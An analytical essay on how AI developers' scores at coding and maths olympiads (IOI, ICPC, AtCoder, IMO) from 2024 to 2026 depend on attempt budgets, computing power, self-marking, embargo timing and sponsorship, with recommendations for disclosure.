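OpenAI published an unusually clear measurement of this effect on its own system. In 2024 it entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training for the contest, in the IOI. The system had ten hours for the six problems and could submit 50 programs per problem, like the students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports three scores out of 600 from the same pool of candidate programs:

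- 156 points on average, if the system had submitted 50 programs at random;
- 213 points with the 50 programs that OpenAI's selection method chose, which was the actual result and put the system in the 49th percentile;
- 362.14 points if it could have submitted 10,000 programs per problem, just above the gold-medal line of about 360.

The model is the same in all three cases. The selection method added 57 points, and letting the judge check every program added another 149. In the first two cases the system could submit only 50 programs, while in the third it only needed to have a good program among all those it had written. So 362 is a fair measure of what the model could produce, but only a user with the olympiad's hidden tests could have found the solutions behind that score.

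Choosing which programs to submit took substantial engineering. OpenAI's harness, the code around the model, had the model write random test inputs for each subtask and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It ranked the groups partly with a learned scoring function, then submitted the best candidates in turn, starting with the hardest subtasks. OpenAI tuned the ranking by simulating earlier olympiads.

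Even this careful paper is unclear about the attempt budget. Its description of the method gives 10,000 candidates for each subtask, but its account of the live contest gives 10,000 for each problem. Every problem has several subtasks, so the total could be several times larger if the figure applies to each subtask.

After the contest was over, OpenAI ran a newer model, o3, on the same problems and checked that they were not in its training data. For each problem, o3 generated 1,024 candidates and submitted the 50 that had used the most computing. With this simple selection rule, it scored 395.64 points, which was above the gold line and 183 more than o1-ioi had scored under the same submission limit. More attempts cannot explain the improvement, because o3 made far fewer than o1-ioi. It may have used more computing per attempt, but the paper does not report the amount.

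Later work on the 2025 problems shows the same two effects. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at NVIDIA reached a gold-medal score with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, by generating many programs and choosing well among them. NVIDIA sells the chips that such methods need. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), by other NVIDIA researchers, reports that their model scored 439.28 within 2,000 generations and 507.66 within 5,000. The gold line was 438.3, so the model cleared it by less than a point with the smaller budget.

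*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), also from NVIDIA, compares training to extra attempts. Its score for 200 attempts uses the best result on each subtask and does not apply the contest's limit of 50 submissions.

| Model, on the IOI 2025 problems | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before contest training (Nemotron-3-Nano) | 130 | 272 |
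| Small model after contest training (Nano-CC) | 291 | 461 |
| Large model after contest training (Ultra-CC) | 304 | 505 |

Training the small model raised its single-attempt score by 161 points, and giving the untrained model 200 attempts raised its score by 142. Someone who saw only a jump from 130 to about 280 could not tell whether it came from training or from extra attempts. The two large-budget scores in the bottom rows differ by 44 points, although the models are only 13 points apart on a single attempt, so the gap between two models can depend on the budget.

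### The informatics olympiad in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, OpenAI entered the IOI's online track for AI systems. The olympiad supplied the problems and the judge, and OpenAI's system had the same five-hour sessions and 50-submission limit per problem as the students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports, citing OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu, that the system placed ahead of all the other AI entrants and behind only five of the 330 human contestants. This time OpenAI combined several general-purpose models instead of training one for the event.

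The announcement left out the hardware and the number of candidate programs. The score itself is reliable because the contest had an official judge and a known submission limit. But the previous year's study had shown how much the private part of the process can matter, and this time outsiders could not see it. Samadi and colleagues complained soon afterwards that companies often claimed gold-medal scores without disclosing their methods.

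In 2026, NVIDIA disclosed much more about its system, but it was not an official contestant and the olympiad did not supervise the run. Ficek and colleagues ran the system during the contest in August, before the problems became public. They report that it used the contest's submission platform and had the same time limits as the students, up to 50 submissions per problem and no internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold medal cutoff was 361.12, and the best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure also given in Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). According to the NVIDIA researchers, no AI system had previously outscored the best human contestant on an IOI problem set.

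NVIDIA's harness worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, the model wrote up to 200 programs per problem, and the harness submitted ten that differed from one another. The judge returned a score for each subtask, and the model used those scores and some earlier programs to write the next batch. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and the harness tested them on inputs the model had made up, then submitted the last ten. The system could therefore write 1,800 programs for a problem to make 50 submissions, while a student making 50 submissions writes about 50 programs.

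NVIDIA's researchers stored their model's numbers at lower precision so that it could make more attempts. The resulting version, which beat every student, was 3.7 times faster than the original, but on a single attempt at the 2025 problems it scored 52.8% of the available points rather than 59.4%. This was a sensible trade, because a large batch of slightly weaker programs is more likely to contain an excellent one than a smaller batch of stronger programs.

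The system ran on 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors at its peak, which would come to at most 7,600 processor-hours over ten hours of competition. Each student had one computer. Ficek and colleagues state that the result is not an equal-resource comparison with humans.

They also ran a simpler version of the harness on the same problems five times after the contest. Its scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0, just below Xu's 498.27, to 545.8. The live result was therefore not just luck, but on another day the system might have outscored every human except Xu. Few developers publish repeated runs that would let readers check how much a result depended on luck.

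### The collegiate finals in 2025

OpenAI and Google announced results from the 2025 ICPC World Finals within minutes of each other. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, and the best human team solved 11.

ICPC wrote the problems for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*, OpenAI said it competed in an onsite AI track, with the same PDF of problems and the same five hours as the students. The finals' local judge assessed its programs in the same way and at the same time as the students'. Google DeepMind (2025) said that Gemini competed remotely under ICPC rules and with the organisers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the students.

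OpenAI's system solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth, for a total of 20 submissions. In a thread started by jonathanirvings on the contest site Codeforces, programmers counted 17 submissions by Gemini for its ten solved problems. These totals rule out the strategy of sending the judge thousands of guesses. One programmer in the thread asked how many solutions the systems had generated and whether they had tested them privately first, which the totals don't show.

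Neither company disclosed in its announcement how many answers its system generated for each problem. OpenAI said that its reasoning system "selected which answers to submit" and that it used no custom harness. The system presumably produced more answers than it submitted, but it could have produced two per problem or two thousand. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) added, after confirmation from OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky, that the models could run code but had no internet access. Running code matters because it lets a model discard many failed programs before submitting them to the judge.

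The companies did not disclose their hardware either. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) repeats OpenAI's statement that its system competed under the same conditions as the students. But ICPC's page, as programmers quoted it in the Codeforces thread, stated that the OpenAI team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". Both descriptions can be true if "conditions" means the problems, the clock and the judge, but not if it includes the computers, since each team of three students had to share one.

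The same ICPC page described OpenAI's run as "under ICPC oversight", and a programmer in the thread wondered what that involved. The judge's verdicts establish that the submitted programs were correct. Bill Poucher, ICPC's executive director, congratulated Google DeepMind and called Gemini's results "gold-level", which also supports the score. Neither statement shows that the organisers checked the computing power, the number of candidates or what people did during the run. By 2026, Google was also one of ICPC's main sponsors, according to *Northwestern Europe Regional Contest 2026*, the website of NWERC, an ICPC qualifying contest. The sponsorship is no reason to doubt an automatic verdict, but it is a reason to ask for more detail when an organiser vouches for anything else.

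OpenAI's claim also combines two systems. Its public model, GPT-5, solved 11 problems, which would have tied the best human team, leaving penalty time to decide the order. An experimental model solved the twelfth, and El-Kishky said OpenAI would not release that model, according to eWeek's *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the part of the result that put OpenAI clearly ahead of the humans.

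ICPC's scoring rules do little to discourage extra submissions. Each wrong one adds 20 minutes to a team's time, but only if the team eventually solves the problem, and time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems. OpenAI's eight failures on the hardest problem would have added 160 minutes to its time without affecting its first place. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that NVIDIA's model solved 10 of the same 12 problems in a later test, two of them after more than 100 submissions each. Even with a penalty of over 30 hours for each of those two, ten solved problems would still have been enough for a gold medal.

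The judge's feedback also affects how much extra attempts help. ICPC tells contestants only whether a program passed or how it failed, while the IOI reports the score on each subtask. Over five rounds of submissions, Ficek and colleagues' large model raised its score on the 2025 IOI problems from 343.9 to 502.0 points, but the number of ICPC problems it solved rose only from 9.0 to 9.6. The researchers attribute the difference to ICPC's less informative feedback. The model also had less room to improve at ICPC, where it started with three quarters of the problems solved.

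The results from open models make the companies' scores more believable. Ficek and colleagues' small model solved an average of 9.4 problems in repeated runs, slightly more than the nine that earned the last gold medal. If a small model could do this a year later, there is little reason to think that OpenAI or Google needed hidden human help in 2025. These tests don't show how much computing power the companies needed.

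There is no newer ICPC result to compare. The 2026 finals in Dubai were scheduled for 15 to 20 November 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, but ICPC now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

### OpenAI as sponsor and entrant at AtCoder

OpenAI sponsored the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals and entered a model in an exhibition match against the finalists. The match was in the heuristic division, where contestants spend hours improving a program for one problem that has no known perfect solution. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won after ten hours, and OpenAI's model came second. Psyho had once worked for OpenAI, according to *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025).

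AtCoder set the problem and its judge scored the programs. OpenAI, like IBM in the Deep Blue match, paid for an event in which it competed. But IBM also hosted its match and could refuse a rematch, whereas AtCoder runs its finals every year and OpenAI's sponsorship gave it no control over the problem or the scores. OpenAI also lost in public and could not conceal the defeat.

Reporters described the entry differently. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) called it a specially adapted OpenAI model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) recalls that it ran without human help under the same conditions as the finalists. It adds that OpenAI has stressed it did not train its 2025 systems for particular contests. A model adapted to long reasoning tasks in general could fit both descriptions. As at ICPC, "the same conditions"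 can only refer to the contest's rules, because a large language model does not run on a finalist's computer.

In 2026, OpenAI was again both sponsor and entrant, and it won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they expected to suit humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), but OpenAI's system won by so much that Psyho guessed people would have needed at least several more days to match its score. In the algorithm division, where programs must give exact answers, it solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter this division the year before.

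The published rules limited submissions only loosely. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* required contestants to wait five minutes between submissions and imposed no other penalty. But in heuristic contests, contestants can score programs on their own test inputs, so a system can try many versions without submitting them. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* added five minutes to a contestant's time for every incorrect attempt, but ranked contestants by points first. OpenAI's system made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems, which didn't affect its ranking because it led by 4,000 points. Neither page sets a limit on computing power.

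Most public information about the 2026 system comes from Borys Minaiev, an OpenAI employee who spoke on the contest's livestream. He said it consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6, without internet access, and a small harness for using more computing power during the contest. OpenAI had said in 2025 that its ICPC entry used no custom harness, so the method may have changed as well as the model. Minaiev also said that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems. That suggests real progress, but it doesn't show how much came from better training and how much from the harness or more computing power.

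A result from the Japanese company Sakana AI shows that a harness can win a coding contest without a new model. The company's agent ran several leading models for four hours and came first in a regular AtCoder heuristic contest, ahead of 804 human participants. Sakana attributes the result to the extra computing power its agent used during the contest.

On the evidence so far, OpenAI's sponsorship did not distort the AtCoder results. The organisers chose a problem they thought would disadvantage their sponsor, and the margins in 2026 were too large for a minor favour to explain. Sponsorship may matter more by discouraging organisers from making certain rules, since a cap on computing power, or a requirement to publish how much each entrant used, would have to be imposed on the company helping to pay for the event.

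### The Grok 3 chart

One dispute over a mathematics test involved developers comparing scores based on different numbers of attempts. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched its model Grok 3 with a chart of results on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Two versions of Grok 3 appeared to beat o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best model available at the time.

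The top parts of the bars in xAI's chart showed consensus@64 scores, for which the model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer counts. The chart gave only a single-answer score for o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees objected. When both companies' models had one answer per question, o3-mini-high scored higher than either version of Grok 3.

Consensus@64 is a stricter measure than pass@64. Pass@64 counts a question as solved if any of the 64 answers is correct, but someone has to know which one it is. Consensus@64 uses the most common answer, so no one has to pick out the correct one. If the correct answer comes up 40% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the vote is almost always right. If the model gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, the vote will usually pick that answer, and the model would do better with a single attempt.

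xAI was entitled to report its 64-answer consensus score, and a customer could in principle use the same method at roughly 64 times the cost per question. But it was unfair to compare that score with a competitor's single-answer score. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. OpenAI's charts did show 64-answer consensus results as an extra shaded section, but they compared OpenAI's models with one another. The practice was therefore common, but that does not make xAI's comparison fair.

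Showing both scores for every model would have ended most of the argument. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that the comparison also left out how much computing power each model had used to reach its best score. Two models may each give a single answer, but one may run ten times as long before answering.

### Whether computing power is part of the system

Developers can defend using large amounts of computing power by arguing that it is part of the system. No one penalizes a chess program for examining millions of positions, and a customer with a hard problem wants it solved, however many attempts it takes. On this view, there is no reason to count a system's attempts, just as no one counts the ideas a student rejects before writing one down.

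The argument works for claims about a whole system. Ficek and colleagues describe their result as "a system-level comparison", and their evidence supports the claim that NVIDIA's model, harness and up to 760 processors together outscored every student within the contest's time and submission limits. It gives much less support to the claim that the model is a better programmer than Xu. A single attempt by the version NVIDIA used would have earned about 317 points on the 2025 problems, far below the gold medal cutoff.

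Contest limits can restrict people and AI systems differently, so a developer's statement that its system competed under the same conditions as people can mislead. A five-hour limit restricts a student much more than a system that can work on hundreds of solutions at once, because more processors allow more computation in the same five hours. The limit of 50 submissions restricts both, but it was designed for people who write their programs one at a time.

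Extra attempts help most when something can reliably pick out the good ones. Contest problems come with precise statements and tests, and the IOI also returns partial scores. Much ordinary programming has neither, so a company that buys the same model and computing power may see a smaller benefit. OpenAI's two scores from 2024, 213 and 362, give an idea of how much perfect checking can raise a score. Newer models are better at checking their own work, which should narrow the gap. For example, o3 wrote slow but simple programs and compared their outputs with those of its faster solutions.

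The strongest point in the developers' favour is that the same results soon take fewer attempts and less computing power. OpenAI's 2024 system needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach a gold-level score. Within months, o3 did it with 50 submissions and about 1,000 candidates. By 2026, NVIDIA's small model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, could reach gold on the 2025 problems with 50 submissions. A demonstration that uses a lot of computing power is often a reasonable forecast of what a more efficient system will soon do, even where it is a poor guide to what customers can afford today.

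Developers could settle many of these disputes by publishing a few numbers with each score: how many candidates the system generated and submitted, how much computing it used, what that cost, and how the score changes with the budget. The last is the most useful, because if two developers each published their scores for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, readers could compare the systems at equal budgets, and a chart like xAI's would not mislead them. The same numbers would show whether OpenAI's perfect score at ICPC took a handful of candidates per problem or many thousands.

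NVIDIA's paper nearly meets this standard. It gives the number of candidates, the submission limit, the peak number of processors, the speed of each configuration and the spread over repeated runs. It does not give the total cost, which the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence expects its AI entrants to publish.

Developers may reply that such figures are commercially sensitive because rivals could use them to work out how efficient a developer's hardware and models are. That is a better reason to withhold the amount of computing power used than to withhold the number of attempts. Disclosing that a system wrote 1,800 programs and submitted 50 reveals almost nothing about how the company trained it.

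## Marking and announcing results at the mathematical olympiad

People mark the solutions at the IMO, whereas coding contests use an automatic judge to decide whether a program works. Contestants write proofs that can run to several pages and may earn full, partial or no credit. What an AI system's olympiad score means therefore depends on who marked its proofs and how. Between 2024 and 2026, AI developers used mathematicians they had invited, former contestants, official graders and other AI models as markers. They also disagreed about when to publish results.

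### How the olympiad marks a proof

Students sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may use pens, rulers and compasses but no books, calculators or computers. Students earn a whole number of points from 0 to 7 on each problem, so a perfect score is 42.

Before the exam, a jury of the national teams' leaders approves a marking scheme for each problem, which sets how many points an incomplete solution earns. For example, a scheme might award one point for finding the right answer and two more for proving half of the argument, and deduct a point for overlooking a special case. The graders keep these schemes confidential.

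The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) describe the marking process, which the olympiad calls coordination. A team's leader and deputy leader assess their own students' solutions. The host organisation provides official graders, called coordinators, who assess the same solutions separately. Two coordinators and the team's representatives then meet and try to agree on a score. If they can't, the case goes to the captain of the group that marks that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury.

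Leaders want points for their students, while coordinators have to give the same credit for the same work to hundreds of other students. The host organisation supplies the coordinators, so to avoid a conflict of interest, the rules don't let them settle the marks of the host country's students. The leader and deputy leader of the country that proposed the problem settle those marks, with help from the problem captain.

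A mathematician who marks an AI system's solution for its developer usually has no official marking scheme, no opposing side and no other solutions to compare it with. This makes little difference if the proof is complete and correct, because any careful expert should give it seven points. But a proof with a gap might lose one point or six, depending on the scheme, and experts who have not seen the scheme can honestly disagree.

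The jury sets the medal boundaries after the marking. Normally at most half the students win a medal, with golds, silvers and bronzes roughly in the ratio 1:2:3, so about one student in twelve wins gold. The gold boundary was 35 points in 2025. It fell to 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), so a score of 30 earned gold that year but would not have the year before. Moving the boundary partly corrects for papers that students find harder, but an AI system may struggle with different problems.

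### DeepMind's 28 points in 2024

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six problems. They earned full marks on those four, for a total of 28 points, one below the gold-medal threshold. The markers were Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems.

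DeepMind picked the markers itself, but they had little room to mark generously. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, so a proof checker had already verified every step, and the score included no partial credit.

The other conditions matter more to what the 28 points mean. People first translated the problems into a formal language that the systems could read. Students don't get that help, although a faithful translation doesn't contain the idea for a proof. Willison quotes DeepMind's statement that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. From that statement, we can be sure of only one solution, worth seven points, within the students' time limit.

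DeepMind disclosed both facts when it announced the score, so readers could see that "silver-medal standard" referred to the quality of the solutions, not to a performance under exam conditions.

### Two gold-medal scores in July 2025

According to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the IMO emailed the company about two months before OpenAI's announcement to ask whether it would take part in a formal version of the 2025 contest, with proofs in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language. Brown said that nobody had offered the company an ordinary-language version.

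Other companies arranged for the IMO to assess their work. Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, wrote that the companies met IMO representatives in person on 16 July, the day of the second paper. That left little time to design a marking procedure for AI systems, since the coordinators were about to mark several hundred students' papers.

An online commenter writing as one of the coordinators said that no formal agreement or regulation governed the AI entries, and that nobody had explained what an "official IMO certification" would certify. The commenter also mentioned other concerns about scientific validity and transparency, and noted that a student who scores zero on a problem still has that mark published.

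OpenAI tested its model without the IMO's involvement. Alexander Wei, who led the project, said that the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, read the official problem statements, and had no tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, and OpenAI finalized the scores once all three agreed. They gave full marks for the first five problems, for a total of 35 points. The model submitted nothing for the sixth problem, and Wei said it "knew" it had not solved it. Wei did not name the medallists or say whether they worked for OpenAI.

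A score of 35 was exactly the gold cutoff, so losing a single point would have meant no gold medal. Suppose official graders would have taken a point off 5% of the proofs that satisfied the three medallists. If such deductions were independent, the chance of all five proofs keeping full marks would have been 0.95^5, or about 77%. At a rate of 10%, it would have been about 59%. These rates are only illustrations, but they show why a panel that can judge whether a model is good at mathematics may not be accurate enough to award it a medal.

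OpenAI reduced this uncertainty by publishing the proofs. Readers complained about the style, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis compared to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker. But readers who worked through some of the proofs found valid arguments. A badly written olympiad proof can still earn all seven points. The published text is stronger evidence for the score than the verdict of three unnamed markers.

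OpenAI announced the result soon after the closing ceremony. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer who had helped set and grade the problems, says this was less than an hour after the students received their medals. The volunteer then went to a dinner for the contestants, where employees of another AI company carrying laptops asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The commenter who wrote as a coordinator described similar scenes at the closing party.

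Neither account names the company, so they do not show how any particular score came about. The volunteer attributes the episode to the early announcement. If that is right, the timing of one developer's announcement gave a rival that wanted to catch up a reason to hurry the graders, which affected how carefully they could mark the rival's work.

Google DeepMind announced its own score of 35 points on Monday, 21 July. Its model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, had also solved the first five problems in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that IMO coordinators and experts had officially graded and certified the results. The full headline of Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) adds that OpenAI "also claims win", but the article treats the two results alike, as the first time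 AI systems had crossed the gold-medal threshold.

Two more companies reported results from that year's problems. Harmonic, a start-up, presented proofs in Lean, so it needed no human markers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, announced a silver-medal score, which shows that at least one developer was willing to publish a result below gold even after two competitors had announced better ones.

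### Conflicting accounts of the embargo

Everyone involved agrees that the IMO wanted companies to wait before announcing results. They disagree about how long, and about what OpenAI knew.

Samin wrote that the companies at the meeting on 16 July agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. Another version at the time was that the IMO had asked for a week's silence after the closing ceremony. That week would have ended on Saturday, 26 July, and 28 July was the following Monday, so the two versions could easily describe the same request. Hassabis gave no date, but said that the IMO Board had asked "all AI labs" to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim.

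Brown's account is different. He said he was the only person at OpenAI who had spoken to anyone at the IMO, and that a board member had asked him only to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI posted its result at about 1 a.m. on Saturday in California (6 p.m. in Queensland), after the ceremony and before the closing party. Brown said the company had waited to avoid taking attention from the students.

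The accounts can all be true if a single board member told OpenAI something different from what the IMO told the cooperating companies. None quotes a message to OpenAI that mentions a week or a date. On this evidence, OpenAI probably kept the only promise it had made, and the accusation that it broke an embargo is overstated.

A better-supported complaint comes from someone involved in the arrangements, whom Samin quoted. This person expected that OpenAI could have joined the meeting if it had contacted the IMO in advance and shown interest in cooperating, and thought the company had in effect chosen not to learn the ground rules. The volunteer grader also objected that an hour was too short, regardless of how OpenAI understood the request, and that the media coverage that followed was mostly about AI models when it might have been about the students.

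The arrangement also rewarded companies for marking their own work, because a company that hired its own markers could publish as soon as they finished instead of waiting for the official graders and then for the agreed date. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025) reports that OpenAI's announcement prompted Google DeepMind to bring its own forward. Hassabis said that Google DeepMind had received permission. The news was more than a week old by the time Harmonic announced its results on the original schedule.

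### What the official mark covered

In Google's announcement, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points, called the solutions "astonishing in many respects" and said that graders had found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. But Scientific American reported that Dolinar also said the IMO could not validate the methods behind AI results.

The two statements do not conflict, since a valid proof does not show how it was produced. The second statement applied to several parts of Google's method. The company said it had given Gemini a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems. The model also explored several solutions in parallel before answering.

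The students also trained on past problems and got general tips from their coaches, so those parts of Google's preparation are not obviously unfair. Parallel attempts are different because no student gets them. None of this affects whether the proofs deserved 35 points, but it does affect what the comparison with a gold medallist means, and the IMO offered no opinion on that.

*IMO 2025* goes further and calls any claim that AI solutions were "officially graded" a misrepresentation at best. It argues that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from marking through channels that everyone in charge of the problems and the coordination has endorsed. Dolinar's confirmation counts against the strongest form of this charge, since he is the organisation's president and stood behind Google's score. But his statement doesn't show that Google's solutions went through the students'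 procedure, in which a leader argues for points, a problem captain settles disagreements and the jury approves the final scores.

The full procedure would probably have produced the same 35 points for five complete proofs. The procedure would have mattered if Google had claimed three points for a partial solution to the sixth problem, because the score would have depended on the confidential scheme and on how coordinators had treated similar attempts by students.

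### The entries of 2026

When the IMO met in Shanghai in July 2026, companies described a more orderly arrangement. Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores for the systems they had entered, dots-note-3.0 from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) and Celia from the electronics maker Huawei. Only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores.

GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students' exam, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. According to Xiaohongshu, the rules strictly prohibited human intervention, and the IMO's organisers graded the submissions. The company claimed the first perfect score by a large language model "under the IMO's official judging process". The qualification was necessary because an investor, Deedy Das, reported full marks for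 four other AI models in his own test.

The announcements also came later than in 2025. The closing ceremony was on Monday, 20 July, and *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported Xiaohongshu's result on the Wednesday evening. The model was still in beta. Xiaohongshu said it would release the model openly "in the near future", which would let outsiders test it.

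These conditions address several of the complaints from 2025, but some are harder to enforce than others. The organisers could check the time limit because they released the problems and received the solutions. Giving companies the problems after the exam also protected the students from leaks. But people discuss the problems once the exam is over, which makes it more important that a system has no internet access. A company that runs a model on its own computers can break a rule against internet access or human help without leaving a trace in the solutions. There is no sign that any company did so in 2026.

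The public also learned about these rules from the companies that gained from the results. The IMO's annual regulations for 2026 do not mention AI entrants. They do allow deputy leaders and observers to sit the exam under conditions that the host sets, but not as contestants. In its closing statement, the IMO (2026) thanks the organisers, leaders and coordinators and does not mention AI systems. The IMO's *News* (2026) lists six items between mid-May and 24 July, none of them about the AI entries or their scores.

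The entrants that named themselves were Huawei, Xiaohongshu and the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose system also reached the gold line. Without an official list, readers cannot tell whether other companies entered. If only these three did, and all won gold, the typical entrant was very good, but if nine others kept quiet about scores of 15 or 20, the three announcements would badly overstate what such systems can do. Selective publication of this kind explained most of the sponsors' advantage in the drug trials that Oostrom studied.

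The IMO keeps every student's results public, including failed attempts, while a company can decide whether to disclose its own failures. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* lists each contestant's points on every problem, including a zero on the second problem for one gold medallist on China's winning team.

Like the IMO, IOAI protects AI entrants. In its own contest for AI models, it releases only percentiles, not private scores for individual models. But it publishes the official ranking itself and reserves the right to make any comparison with human contestants, whereas at the IMO each company has written that comparison in its own announcement.

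### NVIDIA's markers and the official graders

NVIDIA's 2026 entry allows a direct comparison between a developer's own marks and official ones, because the company published the marks that the system's internal markers had predicted. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry step by step.

The system used three versions of NVIDIA's model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release and two that the researchers had trained further on proofs. For each problem, the three versions together wrote 384 attempts in the first round. Each of the two specialist versions then marked every attempt eight times, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, or 0. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 marks were 1.

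If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best ones, added the markers' criticisms and wrote 192 revised attempts. It could repeat this for up to eight rounds. At the end, all three versions marked each remaining candidate from 0 to 7, 16 times each, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

Official graders awarded the submissions 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each, and the other four earned full marks. The system's own graders had scored the submissions at roughly 32. After the contest, the researchers had a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mark the proofs, and its total was also roughly 32.

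The whole difference came from the two problems that the system failed to solve. The four accepted proofs accounted for 28 points, so the internal markers gave the two failed proofs a total of about four points, while the official graders gave them two. A two-point error is small on a 42-point scale, but it could have changed the headline result, because a system with a true score of 27 or 28 would have appeared to reach gold.

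Both sets of AI markers overrated the same two proofs. Their agreement is more worrying than the size of their error, because a second opinion from other companies' models would normally seem reassuring. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that AI markers share a blind spot. Two proofs from one contest are too few to estimate how often such shared errors occur, or to show that self-marking usually gives scores that are too high.

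The researchers tested their markers on a larger sample of 300 proofs from practice problems. They compared rules for accepting a proof, treating the verdicts of the jury of other companies' models as correct.

| Markers and rule for accepting a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General version, all 8 judgements favourable | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Two specialists, at least 12 of 16 favourable | 25.4% | 30.9% |
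| Two specialists, at least 14 of 16 favourable | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Two specialists, all 16 favourable | 1.1% | 81.3% |

NVIDIA used the strictest of these rules and had a practical reason to. Its search could revise a rejected proof but stopped once a proof was accepted, so wrongly accepting a proof was the more serious error. A company that marks its finished solutions for a press release has the opposite incentive. It could choose a more lenient rule, report a higher score, and truthfully say that a panel of experts marked the solutions.

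Even the strictest rule let two imperfect proofs through. The jury took one point off the first for a minor flaw. The second relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its answer, yet all three versions of NVIDIA's model had given it full marks eight times out of eight. Requiring everyone to agree removes errors that markers make independently, but not errors they all make. OpenAI's three medallists could also have shared an error, although outsiders could check the proofs they had passed.

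NVIDIA also let the system continue after the deadline. After nearly eight and a half hours of searching, it produced a better attempt at the sixth problem, which independent mathematicians gave four points out of seven. That would have raised the total from 30 to 33, but the mathematicians did not have the official marking scheme, and the attempt came almost four hours late. Moshkov and colleagues label the mark unofficial and keep 30 as the result. The later attempt would have counted under the time limits that DeepMind allowed itself in 2024.

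The computing figures are the kind of information that Dolinar said the IMO could not validate. The competition run took about 4,800 processor-hours, or more than 500 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors running for the full nine hours of the two papers. The system had found all six submitted proofs after about 1,460 processor-hours, and the remaining computing did not raise the score. It selected the last of those proofs within 100 minutes of the start of its session.

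NVIDIA released the two specialist models, the training data, the code and the submitted proofs. Its 30 points are less impressive than the perfect scores of 42 that Huawei and Xiaohongshu reached, but readers know much more about how NVIDIA got its result, including the points it lost.

### Sponsors that may also be entrants

By July 2026 OpenAI had become a Diamond sponsor of the IMO Association, the body behind the olympiad. On 4 July, eleven days before the first exam paper, the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (2026) announced that the company would give a year's subscription to every gold medallist and every Maryam Mirzakhani award winner.

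The sponsorship is unlikely to affect a mark. Team leaders from more than a hundred countries approve the students' scores, which depend on whether the proofs are correct. A sponsor would have more to gain from influencing other decisions, such as whether AI entries receive official marks, when companies may announce them and whether the IMO publishes the low ones. Under the regulations, the IMO Board acts for the jury between olympiads. According to Hassabis, the Board also asked AI companies to hold back their results in 2025. OpenAI now helps fund the association whose articles govern the Board, after a year in which the two had been at odds over an announcement.

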